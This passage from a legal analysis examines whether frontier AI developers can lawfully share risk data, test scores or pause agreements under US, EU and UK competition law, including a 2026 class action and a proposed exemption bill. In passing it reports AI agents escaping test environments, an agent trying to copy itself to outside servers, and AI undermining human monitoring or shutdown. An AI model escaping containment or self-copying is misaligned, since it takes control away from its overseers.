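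A would argue in its defence that a warning about a dangerous model is most useful before the model is released. The plaintiff would also have to prove, under the rule of reason, that the exchange harmed competition. A would have a reasonable case if B's safety staff learned only that Heron had scored above an agreed level and were not allowed to tell B's product managers, but a poor one if the managers got exact scores every month.

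Finally, suppose the developers exchange their planned release dates and agree that once any model solves 30 of the 40 tasks, all of them will hold back comparable models for 60 days. The plaintiff would call this an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually condemn per se.

Felstead describes a possible way to avoid the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a college football case, the Supreme Court recognised that some industries can't offer their product unless competitors agree on certain restrictions. It also left room for arrangements that courts have little experience of. Developers could argue that courts have no experience of delays triggered by safety tests. But unlike football teams, which must agree on rules to play a game, AI companies already sell their models without such agreements.

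Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to distinguish their case from *Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more receptive to that defense here, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. That is possible, but a cautious lawyer would assume that the agreement is illegal.

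| Exchange | Likely answer | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak signature | Almost certainly lawful | Agreeing to close the same users' accounts |
| Past incident counts | Probably lawful | Adding each developer's number of test runs, a hint at its budget |
| Scores on released models | Probably lawful | Adding the elicitation methods behind the scores |
| Scores on unreleased models | Uncertain | Adding the date on which each model will go on sale |
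| Release dates with a shared threshold for delay | Probably illegal | Penalties for a developer that releases early |

### The old safety zone, applied to AI

The conditions of the agencies' withdrawn health-care safety zone, which a developer might follow to make these exchanges legally safer, fit the frontier market badly.

The safety zone required at least five contributors to each statistic, and METR's pilot had four. Adding SpaceXAI would make five, but a single withdrawal would then bring the number back to four. Smaller developers could also join, though a company with almost no incidents would do little to hide the other companies' incidents.

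No contributor could account for more than 25% of a statistic, and one bad event at one company could easily push its share above that limit. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026. If developers pooled their counts of escaped agents, the others would have to report at least 3,600 between them to keep OpenAI's share within the limit. If they reported 30, the total of 1,230 would reveal OpenAI's figure. Developers could count the July escape as a single incident, but then it would add no more to the total than the escape of one agent.

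The data also had to be more than three months old. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time at the top of its capability index was about seven weeks. A three-month-old score is therefore often for a model that has since lost the lead, which makes it less useful both to rivals and to anyone who wants to know how dangerous the newest models are. But if Heron is still unreleased four months after its test, rivals could still learn about a coming product from its score. A rule for AI would work better if it measured the data's age from the model's release rather than from the date of the test.

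Failing these conditions does not by itself make an exchange illegal. The agencies wrote them for surveys of prices and wages, which are more sensitive than counts of escapes.

### Where sharing becomes an agreement on output

A warning becomes an agreement on output when the recipient promises the sender that it will act on the warning. Suppose developer A tells developer B that a new training method produced an agent that tried to copy itself to outside servers. B checks its own work and stops a similar training run for a month. B has restricted its output, but it hasn't agreed with A to do so.

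If C and D also stop within days, a plaintiff might suspect a secret agreement. But the warning gives each company an innocent reason to stop, which the ferry companies lacked when they raised prices while traffic was falling. B would still be wise to write down its own reasons at the time.

Felstead tests the boundary on a proposal by two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. They all resume once they meet certain safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions, which differ in who promises what:

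- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure but without any commitment. This raises little antitrust concern.
- Developers sign a contract with each other that obliges them to pause. A court could condemn it per se as an output restriction.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. Felstead finds this more defensible, because the auditor is independent and the tests are objective. But A's failure still stops B's work. B would also hardly sign unless it expected the others to, which is how plaintiffs prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.
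- A law requires the pause. Developers that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defecting would make a pause work, but they are also evidence against the developers because, as Felstead points out, they help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

The version with the auditor suggests a workable compromise for risk data. An auditor could collect test results from every developer and warn the others about a failure, as long as the warning didn't oblige anyone to pause. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes developers that collectively slow down from those that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timelines. It also discusses capability checkpoints, under which a developer whose model can exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need safety certifications before continuing.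 Developers could probably agree on how to measure that rate, but an agreement that none of them will continue without the certifications is much riskier.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project is safety-conscious and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but, as Felstead observes, the other company would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI stops competing.

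### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow AI development. That day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. No court has found that the companies made such an agreement.

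Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged violation as "publicly agreeing" to pace the frontier. The companies can answer that agreeing with an essay isn't promising to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman posted that he agreed with Amodei and committed his company to admitting independent evaluators. The post, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), contains no date, limit on training or condition that others do the same.

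The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies said that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone. This is weak evidence of a private deal, because the signatories were asking governments to act. The plaintiffs may find more use for Altman's remark, also reported by Fortune, that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin its safety work. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said that the companies had been talking for weeks, and the plaintiffs will want to know what they discussed.

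The plaintiffs allege that subscriptions are worth less than they would have been under normal competition. If a better model arrives in February instead of November, a subscriber who pays $20 a month has paid $60 for three months of an inferior product. The plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement caused the delay. That could be hard in OpenAI's case, because the company paused or slowed much of its work in response to the July escape, according to Holland & Knight.

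CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their objection is close to the reasoning of *Professional Engineers*, and if they can prove an agreement, the law on this point probably favors them.

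The case is still at an early stage. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. The judge has since refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, as *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November. That ruling is procedural and does not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

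Subscribers' antitrust suits can fail early. In a separate case about Microsoft's cloud computing deal with OpenAI, a federal judge in California dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. But that claim concerned a contract between a supplier and its customer, so the dismissal offers little guidance on how a court would treat an alleged agreement among rivals.

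The suit could also affect how developers share risk data. If it isn't dismissed, the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask for the companies' safety messages to each other. Those messages may combine harmless warnings with commercially sensitive information. For example, an engineer at A might warn B about a jailbreak and add in the same email that Heron probably won't be out before June.

### Why an agency's approval isn't enough

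Even if the Justice Department told the four developers that it had no objection to their exchanging scores on unreleased models, a subscriber could still sue, because the agencies' view does not bind private plaintiffs or states. Businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits, according to an FTC guide that Felstead quotes.

Antitrust damages can be large even if each customer has lost very little. If 5 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months, their losses would total $60 million. A court would triple that to $180 million and add the plaintiffs' legal costs. Even a 1% chance of losing would therefore cost a developer $1.8 million on average, and it earns nothing directly by telling a competitor about a near miss. The chance is far below 1% for sharing a jailbreak signature, but it might not be for sharing scores on unreleased models, and the developer's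 lawyers can easily eliminate the risk by rejecting the exchange.

State attorneys general can also sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, or enforce their own state's law. California has enacted a ban on monopolization that creates a separate basis for enforcement from 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Monopolization mainly concerns dominant companies that shut others out, so the new law matters less for an exchange of incident counts than for an arrangement that puts smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

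### Could a security consortium exclude rivals?

Singh, writing in the University of Chicago publication ProMarket, considers Project Glasswing such an arrangement. Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Instead, it gave access to a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and the security firm CrowdStrike. Members may use the model only to find and fix flaws in critical systems, and they share sensitive information and best practices with each other.

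Singh is mostly concerned about the companies outside the arrangement. Google can use the model to secure its browser before a rival browser maker can do the same. Once attackers have similar models, the rival's users will be in more danger than Google's, and some will switch. CrowdStrike gains a similar advantage over smaller security firms. Singh argues that courts could see the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se, and that members could also break the law by exchanging information. It was also unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies operate critical infrastructure.

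Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He wasn't discussing Glasswing, but his reply applies generally to arguments of this kind.

A more specific reply is that Mythos belongs to Anthropic, and a company that decides alone who may use its product hasn't agreed with anyone to exclude the rest. Singh treats the consortium as plainly a joint act, but a plaintiff would need evidence that the members helped decide who was admitted. The security benefit also extends well beyond the members, since hundreds of millions of people use their software. But that doesn't help the rival browser maker, whose complaint would get stronger the longer the exclusive access lasted.

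Singh suggests that the consortium ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The process could limit how long the access stays exclusive and check that members don't use the model to improve their commercial products. The department issued several such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

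The same argument could apply to the Frontier Model Forum, even if its members share nothing more sensitive than jailbreak signatures. A startup outside the Forum learns about a jailbreak later than Google does, and may lose a customer to Google as a result. The Forum could largely answer this argument by sharing signatures with any developer that can keep them secure.

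## How do European Union and United Kingdom competition rules differ?

Developers that sell their models in Europe must also follow European competition law, even if the engineers who exchange the data all work in California. The main European Union (EU) rule on dealings between rivals is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The United Kingdom has a nearly identical rule, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces. The EU and the UK differ mostly in how a company can get reassurance in advance. Both are stricter than the United States about the exchange itself, because a single disclosure can break the law.

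### What Article 101 prohibits

Article 101(1) covers agreements, decisions by trade associations, and "concerted practices". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) define a concerted practice as companies knowingly cooperating instead of taking the risks of competing, without having reached an agreement. An authority has to show that the companies were in contact, that they then acted on the market, and that the contact influenced what they did. The influence is easier to show because the law presumes that a company that stays in the market takes account of what its competitors told it.

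For example, a ferry company's manager might tell a rival over dinner that the company will raise its fares in May. If the rival says nothing but raises its own fares that month, an American plaintiff would still have to persuade a jury that the two had agreed on something. In Europe, the manager's disclosure and the rival's fare increase would probably be enough to establish a violation.

Some cooperation, such as price-fixing, is so harmful by nature that it counts as a restriction "by object", and an authority doesn't have to examine its effects. This resembles the US per se rule, but the authority must still consider what the companies agreed, what they were trying to achieve and how their market works. Otherwise, the authority has to show a restriction "by effect", meaning appreciable harm to price, output, quality, innovation or something else companies compete on.

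Unlike the US rule of reason, EU law weighs the benefits separately, under Article 101(3). A restrictive agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions, and the companies have to prove all of them:

- It produces real gains, such as better products or technical progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of those gains.
- The restriction is indispensable to achieving them.
- Enough competition remains in the market.

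### One meeting of Dutch phone companies

At a meeting of five Dutch mobile phone operators on 13 June 2001, one representative disclosed that his company was cutting its standard payments to the dealers who sold its subscriptions. According to Mondaq (2009), the operators discussed this and agreed that lower payments were desirable. The Dutch competition authority fined them a total of €88 million. Agence Europe's *Single meeting between competitive companies may constitute concerted practice* reports that the operators appealed and that the Dutch court asked the European Court of Justice for guidance.

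In *T Mobile v NMa* (2009), the European Court of Justice ruled that an exchange of information has an anti-competitive object if it can remove uncertainty about what the participants intend to do. One meeting could be enough to break competition law, and it made no difference that the mobile operators had discussed dealers' pay rather than customers' prices.

The ruling is less of a concern for engineers than for sales managers. One meeting was enough for the operators because they had only one decision to coordinate. A warning about a jailbreak does not remove uncertainty about how a competitor will act in the market.

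If an engineer from developer A mentions at a Frontier Model Forum meeting that Heron will come out in June, the law presumes that developer B, which heard this, will use the information, even if B never asked for it. The European Commission advises the listener to object at once, have the objection recorded in the minutes, and leave if the discussion continues. B can also report the disclosure to the authorities.

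### What counts as sensitive

The Commission's list of potentially sensitive information includes prices, costs, capacity, customers, plans to enter or leave a market, and other important parts of a company's strategy. Its list of generally harmless information includes "health and safety matters", provided they are non-confidential and relevant to the industry in general. Developers could therefore discuss how to test whether a model helps people make pathogens, but the second list does not cover a developer's confidential score on such a test.

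Finance offers a fairly close precedent for AI developers pooling records of the accounts they have banned for misuse. The European Commission describes lenders that pool customer information so that each can judge the risk of taking on a new customer. Such a database doesn't have the object of restricting competition, and it can help newcomers enter the market.

A shared database can still break the law by shutting out competitors. In the Commission's *Insurance Ireland* case, the participants in an exchange accounted for 98% of the market. The usual remedy is to set fair, objective and transparent conditions of access. The organisers may charge a fee and require newcomers to contribute their own data, which suits pooling. The Forum's requirement that members have a track record of safety would be harder to defend if a rejected startup couldn't find out what standard it had to meet.

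As in the United States, combining figures helps less when only a few companies contribute. In a very small, stable group, cartel members who learn that somebody has cheated may retaliate against everyone, even without knowing who cheated.

The Commission sets no fixed age at which data becomes historical, meaning old enough to be harmless. Data may qualify if, for instance, its age is several times the length of a typical contract in the industry. In past cases the Commission treated individual companies' data as historical after one year, compared with three months in the withdrawn US safety zone.

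Information that customers and competitors can both easily obtain is usually not sensitive. But if a developer publishes a yearly safety report and privately sends its rivals monthly updates, it can't use the report to justify the updates, because they contain information the public doesn't have.

Publishing can also carry legal risk. The European Commission considers that a public call for competitors to reduce sales or capacity has much the same effect as a private one, unless the company can show that customers benefit from hearing it. A developer that publicly invites its rivals to slow down together therefore takes a greater risk than one that publishes its incident counts.

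### Auditors and clean teams

Developers can also break Article 101 by exchanging information through a third party. When an auditor passes Heron's score to B, A is liable if it agreed to this, intended it, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A isn't liable if the auditor did this without A's knowledge and A had no reason to expect it. The auditor may be liable too, although it sells no models. A's contract with the auditor should therefore state exactly what the auditor may release, and to whom.

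UK authorities are also interested in such arrangements. In February 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into hotel chains it suspects of sharing information through a data provider, Mayer Brown reports.

Companies that must receive sensitive data can give it to a clean team, a small group of employees who are not involved in commercial operations and follow strict confidentiality rules. Or they can use a trustee, an independent outsider who collects the data and returns only combined results. The European Commission recommends that members of a data pool see only their own data and the final combined results.

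Clean teams may be difficult for AI developers to set up because the people who can interpret a hacking score often also advise on whether a model is safe to release. If B's safety researchers read Heron's score on Monday and advise on the release of B's own model on Thursday, the clean team hasn't kept the score away from B's release decisions. A large developer could assign a few researchers to the clean team and keep them out of release decisions, but a startup with five safety researchers probably couldn't.

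### A quarterly exchange of scores

Suppose A, B, C and D send each other their unreleased models' scores on the 40 hacking tasks every quarter, without release dates. This exchange does fairly badly under the Commission's factors.

| Feature of the exchange | Why it is a problem | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Each score names the company | Rivals learn who is ahead | A trustee removes the names |
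| Scores are exact | Rivals learn by how much | "Above" or "below" an agreed level |
| Models are unreleased | Scores hint at future products | A warning only when the danger is urgent |
| Exchange is quarterly | Each round may reveal the next product | No regular schedule |
| Product managers read the scores | They decide when to release | A clean team reads them |
| Customers see nothing | Only sellers benefit from the information | The trustee publishes the warning once it is safe |

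An authority might call this a restriction by object, since A learns how much competition Heron will face. The developers' best answer is that a score doesn't show whether or when a model will go on sale, or at what price. They could add that nobody has much experience of such exchanges harming competition, though the European Commission notes that it can find a restriction by object even without an earlier case. The developers would probably lose the argument if they put release dates in the same file.

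If the authority had to show effects on competition instead, it would argue that A might delay Heron once it knew its lead was safe. The developers would rely on Article 101(3). They could show a gain because B would learn that hacking ability has jumped and improve its monitoring before releasing its own model. Competition would also remain, because the four would still compete on price and speed.

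The second condition is harder to meet, because it mainly concerns benefits to consumers in the relevant market. Subscribers get a safer product, but many victims of an attack carried out with an AI model will never have paid to use such a model.

Indispensability is the most difficult condition to meet. B could improve its monitoring just as well after a warning that some unreleased model had solved more than 30 tasks, so it doesn't need exact scores from named companies every quarter. The exchange would therefore probably be unlawful in this form, but a warning sent through a trustee might well be lawful.

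Under US law, the legality of the same exchange is merely uncertain, because a plaintiff would have to prove that it harmed competition. In Europe, an authority might not have to prove any effect on competition, and if it did, the developers would still have to prove the benefits. European claimants can generally recover only their losses, not triple damages as in the US, but the Commission and the CMA can each fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

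### When the law requires a disclosure

Article 101 doesn't apply to conduct that national law requires, or where the law leaves companies no room to compete. Encouragement from a minister isn't enough for this exception, and neither is a law that only makes cooperation easier. A developer that shared scores under a voluntary code of practice would still be responsible for sharing them.

Even a real legal duty excuses only what it requires. If a law made developers notify each other within three days whenever an unreleased model solved more than 30 of the 40 tasks, A could safely send the notice. But if A added that Heron had solved 38, thanks to a new elicitation method, and that the launch had slipped to June, A would be liable for those additions in the usual way because the law didn't require them. The UK rule similarly excludes an agreement only to the extent that a company makes it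 to comply with a legal requirement.

In an example close to safety testing, the European Commission says EU rules may allow companies to share information to avoid repeating animal tests. The companies must not also reveal their market strategy, or technical details beyond what the rules require. Where possible, they should share ranges or combined figures.

Current AI law provides little cover of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but the reports go to authorities, not rivals, and Article 78 obliges the authorities to keep them confidential. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act. If Huijts is right, the Act wouldn't even require A to report an escape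 during Heron's tests.

### How to get an answer in advance

Neither the Commission nor the CMA appears to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation by late November 2026. The closest the EU has come is a speech or remark in September by its top antitrust enforcer, who raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, according to *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026). The view in that title suggests the enforcer has little sympathy for agreements to slow down, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may share risk data. The CMA's 24 November statement on Meta's AI agent Muse (CMA, 2026) is about consumer protection. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they don't stop other companies from entering the market or growing.

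Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement complies with Article 101. The Commission used to issue comfort letters and formal exemption decisions (International Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the revised EC Horizontal BERs and HGL*, 2023). Under a notice of October 2022, it can still give informal guidance on novel or unresolved questions. An exchange of AI risk data would probably be novel enough to qualify, as long as the developers actually planned to carry it out. But a guidance letter doesn't bind national courts or competition authorities.

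Developers could also make the exchange part of a joint research project. If the project is lawful, any exchange of information that is proportionate and objectively necessary for it is lawful too. The EU also has a block exemption for research and development, which is a regulation that declares a whole category of agreements lawful. But it covers competitors only up to a combined market share of 25%, which the four largest developers would almost certainly exceed.

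The UK CMA's general guidance on cooperation between rivals resembles the Commission's. ICLA UK, a group of in-house competition lawyers, welcomed the CMA's decision to follow the Commission's draft closely. The CMA's separate guidance on environmental agreements, finished in October 2023, is a better model for AI safety.

Under that guidance, the CMA can count benefits to everyone in the UK when it assesses an agreement that fights climate change. For example, if delivery companies agree to switch to electric vans and a parcel costs 10p more, the CMA can count the benefit to people who never order parcels. Companies can also discuss a plan with the CMA beforehand. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies deal with those it raises, it doesn't expect to take enforcement action against them.

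An AI version of the guidance could count the benefit to people who have never used a model but might be victims of an attack. That would help the quarterly exchange meet the second condition, but not the indispensability condition. The benefit would be harder to measure than it is for climate change, because companies can estimate how much carbon dioxide an electric van saves, but nobody can say how many attacks a shared warning prevents. The existing guidance covers only environmental agreements, so developers can't rely on it. It also wouldn't stop a customer from suing.

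A UK block exemption would give more protection but take time. The CMA began consulting on the technology licensing exemption in July 2024, and the new order came into force in May 2026, according to ABC Money's *CMA issues final guidance on technology licensing deals* (2026). The process took 21 months even though the order mostly kept the existing rules. In an emergency, ministers can act faster by excluding agreements from the Chapter I prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as they did for supermarkets at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

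Developers would need separate answers from the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The EU and the UK published an agreement on competition enforcement on 19 October 2026, but Mayer Brown's *Formalising The Familiar* (2026) explains that cooperation under it is voluntary and each authority keeps full discretion. A favourable letter from the Commission might persuade the CMA but wouldn't oblige it to agree.

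## Do developers need an antitrust exemption, and what would the proposed one cover?

An American agency's reassurance, like a letter from the European Commission, doesn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress can prevent such suits, by exempting an exchange from antitrust law. A bill that would create an exemption has been before Congress since July 2026.

### Four ways to get reassurance

Developers that want to set up a shared register of dangerous incidents and test results have four ways to reduce the antitrust risk.

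The agencies could publish a statement about AI safety, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. A statement would cover every company, including startups that haven't requested one. But it would only describe how the agencies intend to use their discretion, and they could withdraw it. Judges in private and state cases may find a statement persuasive, as Mondaq points out, but they don't have to follow it.

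The four could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on their plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too slow when a researcher has found a flaw that attackers might use next week. The delay matters less for a permanent register, because the developers could ask once, before they start it.

Developers could also notify the antitrust agencies of a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Abbott (2026) explains in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason and that the Act limits damages. Subscribers who lost $60 million, for example, could recover that sum plus legal costs, but not triple damages.

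Just Security considers this Act generally unavailable for AI security because contact between researchers is often too informal for a contract. That is true of an engineer's urgent warning, but a permanent register would need a contract anyway. The Act's definition of a joint venture also includes collecting, exchanging and analysing research information. That would probably cover test results, but it might not cover records of criminals' accounts.

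Finally, the developers could wait for Congress to pass an exemption.

| Tool | Who has to respect it | How fast it works | Effect on private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency statement | Nobody outside the agencies | At once for everyone, when the agencies publish it | None, though a judge may find it persuasive |
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | Nobody outside the agency that wrote it | Often months | None, though a judge may find it persuasive |
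| Notification of a joint venture | All courts | Quickly, once the companies have a written agreement | Rule of reason and single damages |
| Statutory exemption | All courts | Probably a year or more | A defence, if the developers meet its conditions |

### The precedent from 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the model for an AI exemption. Under its antitrust clause, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other deal with a cyber threat, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

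Just Security accepts that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but argues that it made the law dramatically clearer. Its strongest evidence is that Congress still thought a statute was necessary 20 months after the agencies issued their statement in April 2014.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Congress had other reasons to pass the Act, which also blocked lawsuits over the sharing and kept the shared data out of public records. Just Security cites no figures on whether companies shared more because of the antitrust clause.

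In any case, the 2015 Act wouldn't cover most of the register, because it protects only information about cyber threats.

### What the Schiff–Banks bill protects

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsor it in the House. The bill covers the potential for any of six things to happen:

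- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company that one of them controls, steals, distils, weaponises, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
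- AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
- AI improves AI autonomously, creating a substantial risk of one of the dangers above.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, and this either creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above or benefits one of the four countries.

Under the bill, developers could address these risks by exchanging information and lending each other software, hardware, data or staff without violating antitrust law. The bill would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. It uses the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones.

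An exchange must be in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of it may serve another purpose. If A sends B a ten-page report on Heron's escape and one line mentions that the launch has slipped to June, A could argue that the line is insubstantial, but it couldn't argue that about a monthly table of release dates.

B must use the report for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. If B's product team copies A's elicitation method from the report anyway, B loses its protection. A apparently keeps its protection, because the condition applies only to the company that receives the information.

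The protection for exchanges doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 Act excludes all of these, as well as customer lists and plans for future competition. Under the proposed exemption, a release date or a customer's name is therefore not automatically excluded, but A would have to show that it sent them for security reasons.

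The exclusion of boycotts could cause problems when developers act together against distillation, the problem they have most clearly asked for help with. Comparing the account details of suspected distillers would be an exchange of information. But if all four developers agreed to refuse service to the same accounts, a customer they blocked by mistake could call it a boycott. They would do better to treat the refusal as an agreement to limit the use of AI, for which the bill has separate rules.

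The bill requires developers to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before they delay or limit anything together. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. Developers don't have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. An agreement among four developers to hold back models for 60 days after one model passes a hacking threshold is probably illegal today. Under the bill, they could carry it out as soon as they had sent the notice, provided they could later prove its purpose.

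Just Security says the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but that seems too confident for delay agreements. The department must keep the notices secret, so the customers and smaller rivals with the most reason to object might never hear of an agreement. The exclusion of price and cost information also applies only to exchanges, so the main protection in a delay agreement is the requirement to prove an exclusive purpose.

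The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the developers must show it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. A subscriber could still sue, and a judge might well let the subscriber's lawyers read the developers' emails before deciding what the purpose was. The bill would make the developers more likely to win such a case, but it might not save them the cost of fighting it.

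The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the developers' conduct, even if their motives are good, but must show that it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Private plaintiffs can't use this argument. A long joint pause might increase those risks if it let a more careless developer take the lead.

### A shared register under the bill

The bill is written for particular security risks, but an industry-wide account of risk would need a more general register, and only some of its entries would qualify for the exemption.

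| Entry in the register | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Heron escapes from its test | Yes, as a loss of control |
| An agent looks for a way out and fails | Yes, because the bill covers potential harm |
| Heron solves 31 of 40 hacking tasks | Probably, as a sign that it could help build cyber weapons |
| A jailbreak yields instructions for growing a pathogen | Yes, if they would substantially help someone make a weapon |
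| A foreign company distils a model | Yes if China controls the company and national security is at stake; less clearly if it is, say, French |
| A group uses two developers' models for political propaganda | Probably only if one of the four countries is behind it |
| A gang uses a model to defraud pensioners | Probably not |
| A model encourages a user to harm himself | No |
| What each developer spends on testing | No, because it is cost information |

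Ordinary antitrust law would apply to entries that the bill doesn't protect, and the developers could probably exchange most records of fraud or self-harm lawfully under it. But including these entries might endanger the protection of the others. If 300 of the register's 1,000 entries are about fraud and self-harm, a plaintiff could argue that a substantial part of the exchange serves a purpose outside the bill, and that the whole register therefore loses its exemption. The developers would reply that each entry is a separate exchange. The bill doesn't settle which argument is right, so the developers would be wise to keep two registers, one for the entries it protects and one for the rest.

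The bill would let an outside body run the register, because it protects exchanges between any two "non-Federal entities", a term that includes private organisations such as METR. METR would need the same internal controls as a developer.

The protection against disclosure is much narrower than the antitrust exemption. It covers what developers submit to the Justice Department with a notice of delay. The department may use a notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and must not release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The bill does not extend this protection to the register itself. If the developers sent a copy to a federal agency, they would have to rely on the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, or on another statute that applied.

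The bill also lacks the 2015 Act's provisions that sharing data doesn't waive trade secret protection and that regulators can't use the data to punish lawful activities. A developer worried mainly about a fine or a leak would have little more reason to contribute than it does now.

### The Latta amendment

Latta had proposed an earlier version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It covers nearly the same risks and has the same rules on internal controls, burden of proof and secrecy of notices. Its list of what hostile countries might do to AI omits "distilled", but this matters little because its definition of unauthorised access includes distillation.

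The most important difference is who decides whether the exemption applies. Under the Latta amendment, developers have no exemption if the attorney general or the FTC "determines" that they are not acting in good faith or are otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. The Schiff–Banks bill leaves that decision to a court. The Latta amendment wouldn't reassure a cautious lawyer much. If a new FTC chair decided that the developers' register was anticompetitive after it had run for two years, then on a plain reading of the amendment they would lose their exemption in private suits too, perhaps even for what they had already shared.

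The amendment also covers delays more narrowly than the later bill. It protects exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" to delay or limit AI, with notice to both agencies, while the later bill expressly protects the agreements themselves. Developers relying on the amendment could therefore safely discuss a 60-day delay, but might not be protected if they promised each other to carry it out.

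### What happened in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so members often try to attach other proposals to it. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. "Sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption was no longer assured. The Congressional Record lists an amendment to the Senate's defence bill from Schiff and Banks, which may have been another attempt to add one.

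The defence bill was late. By mid-October, only a committee had approved the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties were pushing to add restrictions on chip exports to the final text. The exemption had therefore not become law through the defence bill by then, and it was unclear whether the final version would include it.

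If the current Congress doesn't pass the exemption before it ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Whitesides will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety, according to Lau and colleagues, so the proposal would probably have at least one well-placed supporter.

### What supporters have asked for

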